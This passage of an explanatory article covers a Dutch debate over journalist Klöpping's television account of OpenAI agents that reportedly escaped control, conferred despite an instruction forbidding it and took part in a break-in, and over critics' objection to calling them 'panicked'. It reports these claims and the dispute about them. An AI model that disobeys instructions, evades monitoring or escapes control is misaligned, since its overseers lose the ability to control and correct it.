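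The signatories also dispute that the AI escaped. They argue that an agent needs ordinary software and a network connection, which people can monitor and shut off. They find it odd that Klöpping spoke both of lost control and of OpenAI pulling the plug. But a company can lose control of a system and regain it days later, with the break-in happening in between. The signatories themselves write that OpenAI stopped the experiment once it discovered what was happening, which means that for a time it did not know. Better monitoring might have caught the agents sooner, as they suggest, but a lack of monitoring would explain an escape rather than disprove it.

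The critics make a stronger case against his language. He said that the agents are not allowed to confer but "do it anyway", that they act "on their own initiative", and that they get "in a panic" at the thought that people might catch them. The signatories reply that panic is something a person feels in the heart, lungs or belly, so a system without a body cannot have it. They cite a 1940s experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, whose subjects watched a film of moving geometric shapes and saw emotions in them.

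The letter does not settle the old philosophical dispute over whether feeling requires a body, but the objection to "panic" does not depend on the answer. Viewers can check "do it anyway" against what happened, because the agents had an instruction and acted against it. "Panic" adds a feeling that nobody observed, which makes the story scarier without clarifying it. Klöpping could have left the word out and still conveyed everything alarming about the hack.

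He is not alone in talking this way. When Anthropic withdrew an old model, Claude Opus 3, he wrote in his newsletter about an "emotional farewell" and pointed out that the way the company had done it was remarkable. Anthropic calls this retirement and has promised to interview its models before withdrawing them. A journalist who covers these companies easily picks up their vocabulary, which is a good reason to explain it to viewers who don't know it.

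In *Kunnen bots in paniek raken?*, published on the weblog Sargasso, the linguist Marc van Oostendorp (2026) was more interested in the argument about using human language for machines than in who gets to sit at Jinek's table. He wrote that people would ideally talk about subjects they understand, but that this happens with almost no subject because substance stopped driving talk shows long ago. He linked to a free copy of the letter, which Vrij Nederland had put behind a paywall.

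The signatories give another reason why television programmes keep inviting Klöpping. Scientists who appear in the media too often risk losing standing among their colleagues, which the signatories call the Sagan effect, after the astronomer Carl Sagan. Some academics agreed with the letter but would support it only anonymously because they feared trouble on campus.
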